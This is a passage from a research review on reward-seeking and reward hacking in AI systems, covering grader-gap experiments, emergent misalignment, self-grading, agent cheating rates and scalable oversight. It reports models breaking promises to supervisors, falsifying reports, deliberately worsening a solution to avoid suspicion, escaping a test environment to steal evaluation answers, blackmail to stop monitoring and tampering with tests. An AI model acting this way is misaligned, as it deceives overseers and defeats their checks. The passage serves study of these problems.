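A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. Its documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model needed a certain file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but could get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and broke it.

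| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader's tests would fail unless it edited the file, and decided to make a promise and then break it. A second test, in which the model could avoid a bad outcome only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

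The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed only when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. It is worrying that its honesty depended so heavily on this belief, because a developer who saw it keep its promises in a test could not assume that it would keep them when it expected a different grader.

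### How far the measurement can be trusted

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. It did less well on the other three sets of tasks, where the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

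Two models that Redwood Research had trained separately provided a more independent check. Redwood had rewarded them for any program that passed its tests, and they had learned to edit the tests. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model. The documents never mentioned test-editing, so gpt-oss-120b in particular seems to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy its grader, not just a few tricks.

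The main result has several limits:

- It comes from a single training run. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the rates do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.
- Most of the tasks were short. An agent running a company's research for months would face very different situations.
- The late checkpoint recalled the documents more often in its reasoning. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers that recalled them correctly, but on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers qualified.
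- The researchers had to adjust their recipe many times. If it found no gap in a new model, they could not tell whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed.

None of this undermines the finding that the late checkpoint's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. That meets the definition of reward-seeking used here, but not Turner's stricter test of preferring reward to the task. In the promise test, the choice that earned reward also finished the task. The odd-number example is closer to meeting Turner's test, because the model gave a useless answer to satisfy the grader, but the researchers picked that transcript as an illustration.

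### Awareness of the grader in newer models

Similar signs appear in other models. Højmark and colleagues collect several from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, and from outside evaluations:

- During the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.
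- Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that are not, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.
- A Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then handed in a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
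- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested in the same set-up.

A model's awareness that it is being graded is, by itself, weak evidence that it seeks reward, because a model that understands its situation well will know that developers score its work, whatever its goals. The Fable 5 result is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention, which showed that the model used its representation of the grader to earn reward. However, the model may have used that representation partly to work out what people wanted.

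In the Mythos case, the model gave up part of its score to avoid suspicion, whereas the simplest kind of reward-seeker would have submitted the perfect solution. The model may have been avoiding a larger loss of reward from a later check, or it may have been pursuing something other than the score.

### Other ways to want success in training

Redwood Research calls an AI a fitness-seeker if it wants to succeed in the process that selects AI systems, whether or not it wants reward specifically. The main types of fitness-seeker behave alike in ordinary training but pose different dangers.

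| Type | What it wants | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | A high score for the present piece of work | It may seize control if the work lasts long enough for that to pay |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | A high return for its present action alone | Its actions have less reason to work together on a long plan |
| Deployment-influence seeker | To be the system that developers put to use | It will give up reward to avoid being replaced |

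An episode here is everything that shares a reward. Suppose one copy of a model writes code and a second copy, with its own reward, checks the code for sabotage. If both care only about their own episodes, the checker gains nothing by protecting the writer and will probably report any sabotage it finds, so developers could use it to catch attacks. Redwood expects this to fail once the attacks are too subtle for people to confirm, because the checker would then expect no reward for reporting them.

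The third type is the most worrying because developers might create it by accident. If they notice a model grabbing reward and train it until it stops, they may get a model that wants the intended things, or one that cares more about surviving selection and hides its motives better. Redwood says developers in this position have three bad choices: use a model they can see is misaligned, train away the warning signs, or fall behind their competitors.

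Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. A large grader gap therefore shows that the grader influences the model, but not which of these motives the model has.

### From gaming tests to worse conduct

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models that learn to game easy tasks, such as by flattering a user, go on to edit their own reward (reward tampering). Anthropic said the study showed, in a controlled setting, how gaming "can, in principle, develop into more concerning behavior". The researchers built the path from flattery to tampering themselves, so the study is evidence that such a path is possible, but not that ordinary training follows it.

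In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, came closer to ordinary training by using coding tasks from the company's real training programme that models could pass by cheating. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also pretended to accept their training, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, although nobody had rewarded them for this. When narrow training leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

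The researchers tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, adding a sentence to the training prompt that said cheating was acceptable. Models still learned to cheat, but the broader misconduct did not follow.

Jose and Stastny, who work with Redwood Research, repeated the experiment with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told it that it could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising each test and returning the expected answer. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then looked for misconduct in other settings. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. In another, a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand its AI programme.

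Cheating models trained without permission to cheat averaged between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run, across ten measures of misconduct scored from 0 to 1. Cheating models trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. One version of the prompt gave explicit permission with the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

Both groups learned the same cheats and received reward for them, yet they behaved differently elsewhere, so the reward alone did not determine what the models became. How they interpreted their cheating also mattered, much as breaking a rule may change a person in a way that following an odd instruction does not. This supports Turner's general view of training. But it also means that reward hacking is more dangerous than his distinction between gaming and reward optimisation might suggest, because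 a model can move from gaming tests to sabotage without pursuing reward for its own sake.

The remedy may not be reliable. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom, used other models. Jose and Stastny report that the replication found no measurable benefit from the permission. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide this kind of misconduct until something in the context triggers it.

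Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance, through about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The model came to defend this view even under hostile questioning, but after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. The same method worked when the documents linked cheating to ethical opinions that the model had not previously associated with cheating.

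This raises a question about the grader gap, which also depends on beliefs from synthetic documents. Its coding-style tests are less vulnerable to this problem, since a model probably has no firm prior belief about whether graders like double quotation marks. Beliefs about honesty are more likely to conflict with what a model has already learned. Still, the grader gap measures what a model does soon after reading the documents, whereas Jose and Stastny measured how a model had changed after further training, which is much harder for a planted belief to control.

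### Models that set their own reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the simplest kind of tampering by letting models write their own scores. This resembles a real practice, since developers increasingly use a model's judgement of its own work in training. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles in a sentence. There were three conditions:

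- *Control*: the reward is an outside measure of quality.
- *Honest*: the model also grades its own answer, but the reward ignores the grade.
- *Selfgrade*: the model's grade is its reward.

A model that grades itself gives up no reward by awarding itself full marks, whereas the cleaning robot had to lose an hour's reward to edit its program. Africa and Ting prove that inflating its grade is therefore the model's best choice at any discount factor, provided that honest work earns less than full marks.

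On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while the quality of its work stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. The models' grades exceeded their true scores by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and by 0.55 in the Honest condition, where inflating a grade brought no extra reward. More than half of the inflation on this task may therefore have been ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where right and wrong answers are clearer, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

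Mistral-7B still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so good performance on a task doesn't prove that a model isn't tampering with its score.

The experiment shows that a measure fails quickly when training lets the model control it, but not that the models wanted reward. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, which strengthens whatever preceded a high return. A high grade was itself the high return, so REINFORCE would strengthen the habit of writing high grades even in a model that did not understand what the grades were for. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model could also inflate its grades when they do not affect its reward, to influence whether people decide to use it.

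### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. One test measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

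| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models cheat least, and rates differ widely even within one company, so frequent cheating is not an unavoidable result of training a capable model with rewards. Low rates benefit users, but we cannot infer from them why the agents behave well. A model may cheat rarely because its goal is to do the task, or because it has learned that graders now look for cheating.

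The high rates are also ambiguous. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone. That is a serious failure, but a merely careless or overeager agent would have done the same.

InternetUA reports a more dramatic case outside these tests, in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The harm to Hugging Face was the same whether the agents wanted the score or interpreted the task too literally.

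Any such rate depends on how well researchers can detect cheating. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to search its evaluation records for cheating. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect for certain when an agent uses one, without relying on a judge. However, the program can detect only the planted loopholes, and a superintelligent agent would probably find others.

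### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's cheating rate also depends on the other agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built from released models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

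Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

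Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too. Vaid then changed only the record's entry about the cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations that fit these agents' behavior better than pure reward-seeking. The agents may have taken the label "accepted" as permission, which they often mentioned in their reasoning, and a teammate's code also showed them a method that works. Reward-seeking could explain why they used a cheat that people had forbidden but an automatic check accepted. However, a pure reward-seeker should have little interest in copying a cheat that the record marks as rejected. Nobody was training the agents during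 the experiments, so there was no reward to collect, although they may have been repeating behavior they learned when there was one.

The habit of cheating did not always last. Among agents who had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The rate rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If the agents had a settled desire for reward, the cheating would probably not have disappeared so completely.

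Honest teammates could help reduce cheating. In one experiment, a single warning about the faulty test cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. When the record already showed an accepted cheat, however, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

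### An experiment that could separate the motives

None of these experiments shows what Turner said would prove him wrong: an ordinarily trained model that tampers with its reward signal and puts reward before the task more than 70 per cent of the time. The existing methods could be combined into a better test:

1. Take several checkpoints from an ordinary training run, including the finished model after safety training.
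2. Use synthetic documents to give pairs of copies opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did. Give other copies different beliefs about whether the score affects which model stays in use.
3. Set the copies long and varied tasks, some of which leave a way to change the score without doing the work.
4. Give each model real control over its own training inside an isolated computer system, and tell it truthfully that developers may withdraw it if it misbehaves. Redwood Research calls this an honest test.

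The table shows what each motive predicts:

| Motive | Behaviour follows beliefs about the grader | Still does so if the score cannot affect which model stays in use | Sets its own score to the maximum in the honest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do what people intend | No | No | No |
| A habit of gaming tests | No | No | Only if this resembles a trick it knows |
| To get reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
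| To stay in use | Yes | No | No |
| To pursue a hidden long-term goal | Yes | No | No |

A model that showed the third pattern and passed the 70 per cent mark would refute Turner's prediction. The last two motives produce the same results, so telling them apart would take another experiment, perhaps one that let the model gain influence soon by giving up influence later.

The honest test works only if the model believes the offer. Redwood suggests that developers could build a reputation for keeping their word to models, but a model may still suspect that they will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train it not to. If developers do this, later models may learn to distrust such offers, and the test will stop working. In the other tests, a model that recognised that its beliefs were planted could hide its motives. Both problems become worse as models grow more capable, so a clear result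 for today's models would not automatically apply to a superintelligent agent. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on each new generation of models and track how the results change.

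## Can people score correctly what they cannot judge, and fix errors in time?

An agent that reliably pursues its score will follow its designers' intent only as well as the score captures it. Hibbard, Silver and Sutton all expect people to judge results well enough to teach a machine what they want, and to notice its mistakes in time to correct them. A superintelligent agent would make both harder, because it would do work that no person could fully check and might act before anyone understood what it was doing.

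### How optimisation spoils a good score

Goodhart's law predicts that a score will become less reliable once developers train an agent to raise it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models. They needed more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of these comparisons, optimised a language model against each proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

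In best-of-n sampling, the simpler of their two methods, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The researchers expressed the strength of the optimisation as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward, as scored by the gold model, followed this curve:

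R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Optimisation, d | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The true reward peaks at d = 5. At d = 10 it is back to the original model's level, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original model's. The proxy's score keeps rising, so developers who watch only that score would think the model is still improving.

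With these made-up values, best-of-n sampling would have to choose among about 200 billion answers to reach the peak. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further because each update starts from the result of the last one. Its curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model.

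Some of these results are encouraging. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better true scores. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, so developers may be able to predict when to stop optimising. A common safeguard, which penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, worked much like stopping early.

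### Scores that nobody can hack

Developers might hope for a score that is simpler than what they want but never conflicts with it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a score is possible. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. The kitchen is worth only 1, so leaving it out can't make a higher-scoring choice worth less to the owner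 than a lower-scoring one.

This second result holds only if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. If it can also choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores 0.9 on average and is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. An owner could get a guarantee by restricting the robot to a few fixed routines, but people want a superintelligent agent largely because it would find routines nobody had listed.

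The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves a policy that training would never find, such as a dishwashing agent that happens to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical standard. It requires only that the proxy and the true reward be correlated in the behaviour of some base policy, and counts the result as hacking if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In a simulation where a few self-driving cars regulate traffic, the cars are hacking their proxy if commuters end up with longer journeys than ordinary human driving would give them. By this standard, an imperfect score can be safe to use if its errors are small enough in the situations the optimised policy reaches.

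### The size of the rare errors

Random noise alone would not produce the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues found. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true reward, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Since it did fall in the experiments, the proxies' errors must have been more harmful than this kind of noise.

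*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a reward that is the sum of true quality and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous values are rare but not extremely rare, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward without improving in quality. Suppose it answers as before 999 times in 1,000, and once gives an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. Its average reward rises by about 1,000. A penalty for diverging from the original model hardly discourages this, because nearly all the answers are unchanged.

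However, if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, quality keeps improving as developers relax the penalty. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, between these cases, further optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the tail of the error grows heavier relative to that of the true goal.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is encouraging for those models, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and they expect that later sources of reward could have heavy tails.

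Developers can cap the reward to prevent extreme scores, but a capped reward can still give a catastrophe the highest score. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which makes two trains collide. The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings but gives the collision 1, so it will choose the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever people regard no state of the world as perfect, misjudging the value of a single state is enough to allow such a catastrophe under unlimited optimisation.

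The theorem shows that a catastrophic set of values can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts has the same gap. Because a strong optimiser seeks out the exceptions, Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilising agent.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and argue that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if its objective is fixed and depends only on outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent that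 acted at random would do little harm, because it could not get its code accepted.

Their proof sets a lower limit on the information that people must supply to make such an objective safe. They must identify a great many safe outcomes, because the agent will be unable to reach most of them. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that this could mean millions or billions of terabytes. But the main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalise within a group of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People generalise much better than that. Someone who understands why one blackout is bad can judge most others, and language models have learned a good deal of this understanding from text.

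The same paper proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law: under mild conditions, even a small amount of information about people's preferences can support an objective that improves on doing nothing, provided the agent's capability is limited by the right amount. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a number on the right amount for preference training. They model answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with spread σ, and find that the average gain over the original model cannot exceed:

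σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. With p set to 1 for simplicity, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ. A thousand times as much feedback therefore raises the ceiling by less than 40 per cent. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and may reduce the true reward. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted pattern explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

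### Better graders

Recent experiments show the same rise and fall in a method that developers now use for medical and scientific questions. For each question, somebody writes a rubric (a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects"), and a language model grades each answer against it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a weaker grader and used a stronger one to check its answers to unfamiliar questions. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around the 240th training step and then declined, while the weaker grader's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. To keep the model from relying on any one criterion, they also tried leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, which reduced that fall to about 16 points.

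A better grader makes more difference. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model with a weak grader and another with a strong one. They then counted how many of each grader's new "satisfied" marks a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

| Grader in medical training | Agreement with the panel before training | New marks the panel rejected |
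|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |

The two graders differed by nine points in ordinary accuracy, and the gap grew much larger once a model had trained against the grader. Both made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak grader made about seven times as many.

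The strong grader solved only part of the problem. Judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the original model's when they compared answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded including information, and even a perfect grader would have applied the same incomplete rubrics.

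In these studies, using a larger model with the same grader did not clearly increase exploitation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold scores of language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found that models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader to a similar degree. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs, the gap between the two graders was smaller for larger models, falling from 50 points for the smallest to 40 for the largest.

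So a more capable model does not necessarily exploit its grader more, at least over this range. But all these models were small, and none had to produce work beyond its grader's understanding. The researchers could also measure the damage because they had a stronger judge, and nobody will have one for a superintelligent agent.

Mahmoud and colleagues tried one substitute. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated the probability it would assign to those answers without the rubric. This probability should rise as training improves the model. Within each run, the measure followed the panel's scores closely, and under the weak grader it levelled off or reversed at about the point where real improvement ended. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training, but not to detect that the rubric omits something important.

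### Human approval

People also have weaknesses as judges, and models can learn to exploit them during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with ordinary methods and no intention of making them deceptive. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, which evaluators had ten minutes to test. The researchers knew the correct results, so they could compare how often evaluators approved the models' work with how often it was correct.

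Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. On the reading task, when the reward model was trained on judgements of similar arguments, evaluators accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41 per cent. On the programming task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models learned to invent or select supporting evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tend to try, despite containing mistakes.

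In the programming task, the reward came from two easy tests that stood in for a hurried evaluator, so the model was optimizing a visibly incomplete score. Evaluators with more time would have caught more of the errors. But a superintelligent agent's work could take longer to check than even patient experts have. The researchers also tried a detector that uses a network's internal activity. It identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the models in this study.

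People may also dislike being corrected. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with it. Under pressure from a simulated user, the model kept to the truth 82 per cent of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 60 per cent without special instructions, and 9 per cent when told to agree. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions above the ordinary one.

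A judge who talks with the model may also be persuaded to approve a wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI advisers persuaded people to accept false answers, and found no sign that true answers were easier to argue for. Advisers with a record of being helpful were more persuasive than those with a record of being unhelpful. An agent that had given good advice for years would therefore find it easier to win approval for a bad plan.

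Silver and Sutton's agents would avoid part of this problem because people would judge outcomes they had experienced, not arguments. That helps less when the consequences take decades to appear or when the first bad outcome is irreversible.

### Helping people to judge

Scalable oversight is the name for methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which builds up a series of assistants:

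1. People train a first agent on tasks that they can judge themselves.
2. That agent helps them judge a second agent's work on a harder task, for example by summarising it or checking parts of it.
3. The second agent helps them judge a third, and so on.

Suppose people want an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so they first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow each character's development. These jobs are all easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could check the results. The method depends on work being easier to judge than to produce at every level. Leike and colleagues compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding a route that visits every point on a map exactly once.

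The list of things to check must also be complete, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics failed this way. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the judging and another look for what the first left out.

It is unclear whether errors accumulate in recursive reward modelling, in which each agent helps people judge the next. Suppose each new agent adds an error of 2 per cent and also inherits error from the agent that helped to judge it. If it inherits half of that agent's error, the total never exceeds 4 per cent. If it inherits one and a half times that error, the total passes 26 per cent by the fifth agent. Recursive reward modelling could therefore work very well or fail quickly, depending on how much error each agent passes on, which developers would have to measure.

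Debate uses a model's ability to criticise. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and point out flaws in each other's case. A judge who knows less than either copy picks the winner, which gets the reward. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. For example, if one copy says that a 200-page contract contains no penalty for late delivery, the other can quote the clause that contains one, and the judge has to read only that clause.

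Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. A related experiment helps to explain why debate works better than a single adviser. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged answers from an AI that was right half the time. They accepted many wrong answers when the explanations only supported the answer. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when the explanations gave points for and against.

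The story questions suited debate because a short quotation could often settle them. In a dispute about whether a new technology will be safe in thirty years, there may be nothing comparable to quote. The two copies might also make the same mistake, and then neither would expose it.

Weak-to-strong training does not require the supervisor to be right every time. A weak supervisor labels a set of tasks, making some mistakes, and developers train a stronger model on those labels. They then test the strong model against correct answers. For example, if the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would score 90 per cent if trained on correct labels but scores 80 per cent when trained on the supervisor's, then training has recovered two-thirds of the 30-point gap between the supervisor and the model trained on correct labels.

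Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels can work because the model may already understand the task and need the labels only to learn which task people mean. The model may learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes along with the correct labels if the mistakes are systematic, but it has little to gain from learning irregular ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that strong models consistently did better than their weak supervisors. However, the models recovered much less of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. That is discouraging because reward models are trained to predict preferences.

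In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured the gap between overseer and model with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They rated how well models of different strength played each side of four games. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would normally win about ten games in eleven, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in debate and 9 to 14 per cent in the other three games, which included finding a hidden flaw in a program. The rates fell further for stronger models. The games are simplified and the models are old, but the results suggest that the choice of task matters as much as the size of the gap.

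### Correcting an agent in time

People don't have to judge perfectly if they can fix mistakes as they appear. Silver and Sutton rely on this when they let users adjust the mix of signals that makes up an agent's reward. In *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, Byrnes goes through their examples and asks what a very capable agent would do with each reward.

An agent rewarded for its user's fitness could force the user to exercise endlessly and stop anyone from switching the agent off. If a wearable tracker measures exercise by counting steps, the agent could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward includes sleep, the agent could drug the user. An agent with five years to teach somebody Spanish could make copies of itself to earn or steal money, in case the money is useful, and then bribe the examiner.

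Byrnes thinks adding the user's satisfaction does not help, because the agent could force the user to report satisfaction or, like Hibbard's machine, make the user easier to satisfy. He compares the adjustable reward to a snake pit with a hundred dimensions, because a clever method of choosing among mixtures of signals is no use if every available mixture is dangerous to maximise.

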